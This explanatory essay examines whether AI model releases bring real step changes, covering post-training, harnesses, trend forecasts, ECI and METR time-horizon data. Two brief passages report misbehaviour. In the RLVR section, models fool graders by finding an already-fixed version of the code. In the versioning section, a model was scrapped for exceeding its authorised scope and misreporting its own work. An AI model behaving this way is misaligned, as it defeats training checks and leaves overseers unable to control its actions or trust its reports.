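# Do new AI models improve in jumps? Post-training, perceived step changes and how to test them

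## The dispute and how models change between releases

Some people who use AI language models every day report that a new release is suddenly far better than the last one, even when its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have changed by only a few points. Others notice no improvement between releases even when scores rose sharply.

The best-known report of a jump comes from programming. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called both models incremental improvements, but said that coding agents (programs in which a model writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision) became reliable enough for daily use that month. The Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun described the opposite experience in *박사급이라면서 왜 이렇게 답답하죠?* (2026), roughly "If it's PhD-level,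 why is it so frustrating?" It reported that in under two years leading models went from solving 30-odd percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, to more than 80%, while users' own experience lagged behind. Whether both accounts can be right depends on what a company changes when it releases a new model.

### From raw text to a working product

Developers start with pretraining, in which they run an enormous quantity of text through the model, have it guess missing fragments, and adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output). The result is a base model. The computer scientist Cal Newport explained in *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (2026) that most of a language model's general ability comes from this stage. A base model is awkward to use because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Testers used to put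 three to eight or more solved examples before each question so that the model would continue the pattern, according to the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

Post-training is all the training a developer does after pretraining. Developers show the model good answers to imitate and steer it towards answers that people prefer. Since late 2024, they have also put much of their effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which they set the model tasks whose results a computer can check and reward it when the check passes. Newport's essay *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up.

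In an essay excerpted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and later head of AI at Tesla, described RLVR as the major new training stage of 2025. Models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps, without being shown how. Karpathy also thought RLVR explained most of that year's progress. According to the account relayed in Willison's year-end review, *2025* (2025), the companies kept their models at about the same size and ran reinforcement learning for much longer.

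Developers call the setting in which a model attempts an RLVR task an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, give several examples. For a bug repair, the environment is a snapshot of a software project with some tests failing, along with tools to read and edit its files. For office work, it may be a clone of Excel, and the task may be to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. The model makes many separate attempts at the task. A grader, usually a program but sometimes another model with a marking scheme, scores each attempt. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make whatever the successful attempts did more likely.

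The way training assigns credit affects which skills improve. Common algorithms compare attempts at the same task. In simplified form, an attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. If 2 attempts out of 64 pass, the average is about 0.03, so a pass earns roughly +0.97 and a failure −0.03. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, every attempt's credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Useful tasks are therefore difficult for the model but still possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, and a task that the model passes about 70% of the time may already need replacing.

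Most of these tasks cost from $200 to $2,000 each, and a faithful replica of a product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. The first tasks covered mathematics and programming, but the interviewees expected office work, such as expense reports and customer databases, to grow quickly. Scale AI supplies training data to several large developers. One of its product heads said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that reinforcement learning had grown from probably less than a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months. So where a new model improves depends partly on which environments its developer has built or bought.

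A task can be easy to check and still hard to train on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observed that progress on operating websites has been slow, even though anyone can verify that the right item was ordered. A thousand agents can work at once on identical copies of a code project, but Amazon will block a thousand bots at its checkout. Models also find ways to fool graders, which worried Barber and Denain's interviewees more than anything else. For example, a model may pass the tests by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and training then rewards it for doing so.

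The model itself only turns text into text. To make it useful for work, developers wrap it in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A coding harness such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex prompts the model for a plan and then for each piece of code, runs checks, and retries when something fails. Newport, drawing on leaked source code, described Claude Code as full of rules that Anthropic's programmers had written by hand from their own knowledge of programming.

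### What can change under a version number

A company can alter nearly all of this without pretraining a new base model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called V3 at the end of 2024 and, a few weeks later, R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The newsletter writer Zvi recounts in *2025 Year in Review* that it was R1, not V3, that reached the top of the app store and shook the stock market.

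A model's scores can also change a lot with the conditions it runs under, as several cases collected by Lambert show. In an extreme result from a single environment of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. Three bugs in the software that runs the open model Kimi K2 kept its rate of successful tool calls below 20%. After engineers fixed them, the rate was 99.9% with the same weights. Giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, raised its score by 6 to 15 points. By comparison, Lambert regards a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise.

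A release can also change the price along with the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) announced a 20% cut in Astra's price per token (the fragment of text by which companies bill usage), models that need fewer tokens for demanding tasks, and training aimed at better slides, spreadsheets and documents. A customer who gets better results that week may have a more capable model, or may just be able to afford more attempts.

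Outsiders cannot tell from the version number which of these happened. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model did not stay within its authorised scope, or report on its own work, as well as the company wanted. The number therefore went from 6 to 6.2 for reasons that had little to do with the size of the improvement. Maier's *Both Columns, One Vendor* (2026) makes a broader complaint about the launch page for Claude Opus 5.5. The seller of a hosted model controls settings that affect its quality and that the buyer cannot see, so customers cannot check a comparison between the new model and the old one, however honest it is.

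### Two claims that people run together

People who say AI models improve suddenly usually claim that post-training on new tasks causes the jumps, and that the jumps seem larger to users than they do in test results.

Either can be true without the other. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of spreadsheet tasks, its score on an independent spreadsheet test doubles, and accountants notice. Post-training caused that jump, and the test measured it. But someone who had only used ChatGPT's free voice mode and then opened Codex with a paid account would also see a sudden improvement, though no new training run was involved. In remarks that appear in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy described a similar divide between people who judge AI by outdated free products and people who judge it by the newest models in professional harnesses, and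 said the two groups talk past each other.

A model can also score higher on tests without seeming better to users, and can even annoy them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the user feedback was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user had asked for.

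A jump, or step change, is a rise at one release well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. This differs from a trend that has become steeper, though someone who checks on AI only twice a year will have trouble telling them apart. The two can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a one-off rise and a faster trend when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

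### Four explanations for a reported jump

When someone says a new model is much better, it may have made a broad gain, meaning it also improved on tasks the developer did not train it for. According to Dwarkesh, the large companies are betting on broad gains. They expect practice on millions of checkable tasks to add up to general problem-solving skill, including the ability to work for weeks on an open-ended job despite errors and ambiguity.

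The gain may instead be targeted, limited to the trained tasks and closely related ones. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. Rane also said the companies' models were becoming less alike, as some labs concentrate on coding and others on businesses or consumers. A programmer and an accountant could then both be right even if they gave opposite verdicts on the same release.

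A third possibility is a change in the model's harness, settings or price rather than in the model itself. Some of the excitement over DeepSeek's R1 came from its app, which was clean and free and showed most people a model's written reasoning for the first time. Zvi notes that DeepSeek's next few releases didn't cause similar excitement.

The person judging the models may also have changed. The November 2025 coding models came out just before the December holidays, and Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalls that many people spent the break experimenting with them and were ready to use them for real work by January. A month of practice changes what people get out of a tool, and so does deciding to give it harder jobs.

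These explanations can combine. If a programmer has to correct a coding agent so often that it saves no time, a modest gain in reliability may make delegation worthwhile. The programmer's working day then changes far more than the model did. Willison (2026) describes something like this, with models getting incrementally better until they cross an "invisible capability line".

### Where the main parties stand

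Karpathy and Willison think coding agents crossed a real threshold at the end of 2025. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), said they "basically didn't work before December" and basically have worked since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found its speed-up in measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Newport argues that the gains come from tuning models and harnesses for such work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that scores overstate usefulness, because a measure that requires success only half the time does not address reliability. Naam reached a similar view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* in November 2026, using data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google.

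Newport, Marcus and Karpathy disagree less about coding than the tone of the argument suggests. Newport grants that better models and better harnesses together crossed a threshold of usefulness for programmers. Marcus calls Claude Code a real advance. Karpathy agrees that fields with checkable answers gain the most.

They differ over the cause. Newport gives most of the credit to the harnesses, and Marcus also points to tools around the model. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, credits most of a year of RLVR training, especially when the resulting models ran inside those harnesses. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 made it dependable enough for Willison's daily work. This suggests that the improvement came from the model, though the companies were also improving their harnesses over the same months.

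They also differ over how far the gains extend, and the evidence on that has changed. In August 2025 Newport thought post-training could make products incrementally better but could not produce more large leaps in ability. By November 2026 Willison counted three inflection points in twelve months, and was unsure whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made a fourth. The most recent of the three concerned 3D modelling and game design. Asked to make a dull strategy game a lot more fun, Claude Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing it, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. Fun is much harder to check than whether software passes a test, so the case counts against the idea that only checkable skills improve. However, it is one developer's opinion of one game, and Epoch AI's measures cover too little outside programming and mathematics to confirm or contradict it.

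## Testing whether measured capability jumped

Nearly every new model scores higher than the one before it, so a higher score establishes a jump only if it also exceeds a forecast.

To make the forecast, take one measure and the models that came out before the release in question. Plot their scores against their release dates, draw the straight line that fits best, and extend it to the new model's date. The surplus is the new score minus the height of the line on that date. Dividing it by the yearly gain turns points into time:

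time ahead of trend = (score − forecast) ÷ gain per year

Suppose the best models have gained 15 points a year, the trend line is at 140 on release day, and the new model scores 143. It is 3 points above the line, or a fifth of a year's gain, so it arrived about ten weeks early. If it had scored 139, there would have been no jump on this measure, however much people liked using it.

This way of sizing a jump comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of sudden leaps in technology. It classed a leap as moderate if it brought 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate at once, and large if it brought at least 100 years. Across 38 trends, it found 88 leaps that were at least moderate, 39 of them large. On a stricter count, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that were both large and a clear break with the past. These totals don't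 measure how common leaps are, because the group went looking for them. AI Impacts (2019) reports starting from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora.

The jumps claimed for new AI models are smaller than ten years of progress, so a test for them needs a lower threshold. That threshold can be based on how far earlier models' scores fell from the trend line. If they were often 4 points above or below it, a new model scoring 3 points above it is not unusual. This scatter can be used to calculate a 90% prediction interval, a band that should contain the next result nine times in ten. A release that scores above the band may be a step change.

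Even then, about one release in twenty will score above the band by chance. Someone who checks thirteen releases in a row has roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm. It is therefore wise to choose the measure, the earlier models and the bar before the new score comes out.

### A step or a steeper line

A surplus can also appear because the trend has become steeper. Suppose again that models had been gaining 15 points a year. In one scenario, a release adds 3 extra points and progress then continues at the old rate. In the other, no release stands out but the rate doubles to 30 points a year. The table gives the surplus over the old trend.

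| Time since the change | One step of 3 points | Rate doubles to 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | 3 | 0 |
| Ten weeks | 3 | about 3 |
| Six months | 3 | 7.5 |
| One year | 3 | 15 |

At ten weeks, the score is the same in both scenarios, so that result alone can't distinguish them. Later releases can, because models stay ten weeks ahead of the old trend after a step but pull further ahead every month after a change of slope. Saying in launch week that "the curve has bent" is therefore a guess about how future models will score.

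### What a point is worth

The calculation assumes that a gain of 3 points means the same thing everywhere on the scale. With percentages on a test, it doesn't. Exam designers handle this with item response theory, which in one common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones.

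When a = 1, a model whose ability is two units below a question's difficulty (θ − b = −2) answers correctly 12% of the time. Raising its ability by two units brings its accuracy to 50%. The same increase takes a model that starts two units above the difficulty from 88% to only 98%. The first gain is 38 percentage points and the second is 10, although ability rose equally and the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 7.4 in both cases.

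A half-solved test can thus make steady progress look like a leap, and a nearly solved one can make it look like a stall. The same gain also looks much smaller on a test with low discrimination (a), meaning one that separates models poorly. With a at 0.5, moving from −2 to 0 raises accuracy only from 27% to 50%.

A similar problem arose in an earlier dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 researchers reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and the grader accepts only perfect answers. The score is then p to the tenth power. As p rises evenly from 0.7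 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness disappeared. They compared models of different sizes, not successive releases, but an all-or-nothing grader can distort either comparison.

Epoch AI tries to avoid these distortions with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from models' scores on it, and rates each model by how well it scored given how hard its benchmarks were. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

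The index has weaknesses of its own. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to get a score. A highly specialised model may score poorly despite being excellent in its field, and training a model for benchmark tasks can inflate its score.

Some critics doubt that any such scale can work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that phrases like "a big leap" need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature, and that AI has no scale of this kind. A small rise in a benchmark score may accompany an enormous change in what a model can do, or the reverse. On this view, scores can rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are.

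The objection is right about distances, but it weakens some claims more than others. It most weakens claims of acceleration, because stretching the top of the scale turns a straight line into a curve. It has less effect on claims of a large break at one release, because a smooth change of scale bends the line without hiding the gap. Measuring how many months a model is ahead of trend helps a little, because months are real units even if ECI points are not. But the forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the trend, so it is worth checking more than one shape and more than one measure.

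### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study, using four measures. The first was the ECI, which it extended back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line. The third measure combined several mathematics tests using the item response formula above. The fourth came from WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

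The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line for the whole period. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest, which allowed both a step and a change of slope. For the third, they estimated from the data whether and where a single line should break. The other five bent upwards at different rates, from a mildly accelerating line through quadratic, power and exponential curves to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

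A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so the researchers compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the early models only, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. Then they added the next model to the early group and repeated the process. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, for instance with only record-setting models or with only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

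The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because over the same few months models began writing out their reasoning and developers used more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

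WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not emphasised in training. The lack of acceleration would fit a gain concentrated on the kind of work models had been trained to do. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break reliably.

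The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The study is therefore good evidence of a change in late 2024, but weaker evidence of how widely that change spread.

### Which releases stand out

Epoch AI later repeated the ECI part of the analysis with data to 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. Epoch also published the trend line and 90% band for each group, so anyone can work out how early a particular model arrived. The table shows this for seven record-setting models. It compares OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, two of the first reasoning models, with the older trend, and the rest with the newer one.

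| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Trend | Top of band | Time ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 132.6 | 137.7 | 7 to 8 months |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 134.3 | 139.2 | about 16 months |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 145.7 | 148.9 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 150.1 | 153.5 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 154.1 | 157.9 | 4 weeks behind |
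| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 160.1 | 164.8 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 162.0 | 166.9 | 2 weeks |

Only o1 scored clearly above its band. Even the bottom of its own interval, 140.9, is above the highest score that the old trend made plausible. The smaller o1-mini, released three months earlier, was more than half a year ahead of the trend but still just inside its band. A careful observer could therefore have identified a step by December 2024, but not in September. The old trend line isn't a pure forecast, because Epoch fitted it partly to two models that came out after o1. Both scored above the line, so including them made the test slightly harder for o1 to pass.

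The surplus of o1, about 8.4 points over the old line, also shows how a step and a change of slope can combine. When o1-mini appeared, the new line was already 4.7 points above the old one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By December the steeper slope had added roughly 2 more points, and the remaining 1.7 points were specific to o1. Somewhat more than half of the surplus was therefore a step that arrived with reasoning models as a group.

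All the record-setting models since then have stayed within the newer band. GPT-5.5 Pro was the furthest above the line, at 1.6 points. Claude Fable 5, which held the record when Epoch collected its data, was half a point above it. Its interval is more than 6 points wide and overlaps almost entirely with that of GPT-5.5 Pro, so the ECI doesn't establish which of the two is more capable.

This does not prove that every release since 2024 was ordinary, because the band is wide. To clear it in June 2026, a model had to be about 5 points above trend, which equals four months of progress. The test would therefore miss a release that came three months early, even if its makers found it remarkable. The threshold keeps rising as the forecast moves further from the data. A model from the autumn of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, would need an ECI between 172 and 175, depending on its exact release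 date, to count as a step. The trend line reaches 168.8 at the start of December.

### Time horizons and their error

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on its site, explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

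A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, or that it will succeed in half its attempts at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates are rough. One of the main researchers behind the measure, writing for METR, put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The error is this large because there are too few hard tasks. According to METR (2026), the suite had around 230 tasks in about 80 families, but most were too short to reveal much about the best models. *How to game the METR plot* says that just 14 tasks heavily influenced the estimates for leading models. It also shows how the curve can mislead.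 Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because failing every task between two and four hours pulled the curve down.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is eleven months of progress at METR's estimate at the time of 89 days per doubling. The interval is therefore too wide to show whether the model was ahead of or behind most of the releases around it. Errors for two models tend to be correlated, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this implies, but METR's researcher still saw little point in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

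Changing the tasks can also shift the trend. METR (2026) revised its suite in January, adding longer tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. Most of the longest tasks also lacked human timings, and a METR researcher worried that consistent errors in the estimated task times could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

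By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. That month it published an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which caused alarm online. Marcus cited a graph by Ramez Naam and replied that the model was not far off trend on the ECI, a broader measure. Both results can be right if Mythos improved more at software than at other things. They could also differ because one of the measures had too few hard tasks.

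METR has since added much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on the harder tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's original long-run trend was much slower, with a doubling every six or seven months. January's estimate was faster, at 89 days, but it used different tasks, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

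A doubling time makes it easy to express a jump as months ahead of the trend. If the trend predicts a time horizon of 12 hours and a new model reaches 24, the model is one doubling, or 3.6 months, ahead. But measurements of the time horizon can be off by a factor of two in either direction, so a jump of this size would be at the edge of ordinary measurement error. The time horizon is therefore much better for tracking a trend over several years than for ranking models released within a few months of each other.

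The speed may also depend on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, described new tests of judgement in the same update. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure judgement at only one moment, so they don't show that it is improving slowly. They are still a reason not to treat the 3.6-month doubling for checkable tasks as the rate for all work.

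### Has the line steepened again?

The strongest evidence for a new acceleration in 2026 comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for about eleven weeks and which included results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

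Even the lower bound is an increase, but outsiders can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later one look faster by comparison.

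Another reason for caution is that one developer can speed up without the frontier doing so, as public scores show. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's best score rose about 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 13 points a year. It then rose almost 16 points in little more than eight months, up to Claude Fable 5. That is 22 points a year, about 1.7 times the earlier rate. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind GPT-5 and finished it in the lead, while the highest score across all companies stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. Some of Anthropic's acceleration was therefore catching up. This comparison is crude because it uses only two endpoints for each period, and it leaves out the unreleased models in METR's data.

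Including unreleased models can also change whether a rise looks like a step or a slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI), Zvi grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. Adding the internal models fills in the period after Mythos, and the faster trend then fits better. This is the ten-week problem from the earlier table, and here the deciding results are inside the company.

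*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement had driven the recent leap in its models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026).

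The two statements could both be true. AI could be doing more of the work while other sources of progress become harder to find, which would keep the trend line straight, or the leap may be too recent to have bent it. Outsiders know the company's conclusion about its index but can't refit the trend themselves. Anthropic reported acceleration and DeepMind reported steady progress, but they used different indexes, so their results aren't directly comparable.

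### More releases, smaller steps

How much a new model improves on the previous one depends partly on the time between their releases. If the best score rises steadily by 14 points a year, yearly releases would each bring a 14-point gain, while releases every seven or eight weeks would each bring a gain of about 2 points.

Epoch's records follow this pattern. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and led the index for almost a year. The lead then changed six times in 2024, seven times in 2025 and four times in the first half of 2026. Between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5, the record rose by nearly 26 points in twelve steps, an average of 2.2 points every 53 days. Scores typically have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points in each direction. Progress was more than twice as fast as around the time of GPT-4, but most steps were too small to measure confidently with the index.

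GPT-5, which disappointed many users, scored only 2.5 points higher on the index than o3-pro, released two months earlier. But it scored 24 points higher than the original GPT-4. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, GPT-5 would have been the largest jump in the index's history. Holding a model back can make the next release look like a bigger jump. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers compared GPT-6.2 with an older model and saw any progress made in between all at once.

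Frequent releases can also mislead an analyst, because a fit that counts every record equally gives extra weight to months with many records. To guard against this, Epoch also ran its April analysis on daily values, using a straight line to fill in the days between records, and still found the acceleration.

Even for a single model, the size of the jump depends on which earlier model it is compared with. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record, held by GPT-5 Pro, by 2.8 points. Someone who used only Google's models would naturally compare it with that June's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 7.2 points. Ordinary progress at the frontier would have added about 6.4 points in those five and a half months. Gemini users got a much better model that day, although its score was still a point below the trend.

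## What post-training on a new task changes in a model

A trend line can show that a model is better than the trend predicted, but not whether training taught the model something new or made it better at using abilities it already had. The difference is easier to see when we follow training on a single task.

### Training on one new task

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write how-to instructions. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on subjects from cooking to law, set aside 7,000 for testing and kept the rest for training. In a typical exercise, the model has to explain how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment.

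The model writes several sets of instructions for the same goal. A second model, which the researchers trained as a grader, compares each set with the original from the web and fails any with an error that would stop someone reaching the goal, such as leaving out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. Training then shifts the model towards the passing attempts, and the cycle repeats. This is a looser version of RLVR because no program can check instructions like these, and the grader agreed with human judges only about 80% of the time. Even so, test scores rose by more than 10 points for all three models the researchers trained.

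During this process the model receives only a pass or a fail, never the original instructions. Training can strengthen only what has appeared in at least one of the model's own attempts.

That is enough to produce a leap in the score. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 20 attempts. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, follows from the chance that they all fail:

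pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pass@20 = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The chance of passing on one try rises from 5% to 21% after four rounds, 57% after eight and 87% after twelve. After about nine rounds, the model does as well in one try as it used to do in 20. A user who asks only once would call this a different model, even though it has learned no new facts or methods.

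A problem that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts is another matter, since a batch with no successes teaches it nothing.

### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

If training only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get many tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and compared each base model with a version trained with RLVR.

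The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of practice problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

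It may seem odd that training could lower a model's chances when it has many tries. An invented test of 100 problems shows how it can happen:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it ever solves | 60 | 50 |
| Success rate on each of those | 5% | 90% |
| pass@1 over the whole test | 3% | 45% |
| pass@256 over the whole test | 60% | 50% |

Training has made the model's usual ways of reaching an answer much more likely and displaced some rare ones that it needed to solve ten of the problems. The average score is 15 times higher, but there are fewer problems the model can solve at all.

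A model with 256 tries at a mathematics problem may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. They found the same pattern in programming, which is a better check because code hardly ever passes a full set of tests by luck. They also found that, on two competition problems, the base model was already quite likely to write the trained model's solutions.

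Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen model that had learned new methods from DeepSeek R1's solutions stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts each was given.

Nobody can list everything a pretrained model has learned, so it is hard to prove whether it had a skill before post-training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with scrambled symbols and set problems in arithmetic that wraps round at 11, as hours do on a clock. In some problems the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number, and in others it had to work out the starting number from the result. It could work forwards through the operations or undo them from the end, and each method suited one type of problem.

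The researchers first trained three versions of a small Qwen model on examples. One learned only the forward method, one only the backward method, and one a random mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on problems of two to five steps. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95%.

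Most of the mixed version's gain came from learning which method to use for which problem. A smaller part came from making fewer slips in carrying out the methods, and no new method appeared. A score taken before reinforcement learning can also be a poor predictor of performance afterward, since all three versions in this experiment had looked equally good beforehand.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

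Both studies used small models and short problems. On longer tasks, the distinction between a more reliable model and a more able one becomes less clear. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that gets each step right half the time will finish about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 tries. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will finish 36% of the time. Measured by pass@256, the model has gained a new ability, although it only learned to carry out familiar steps more reliably.

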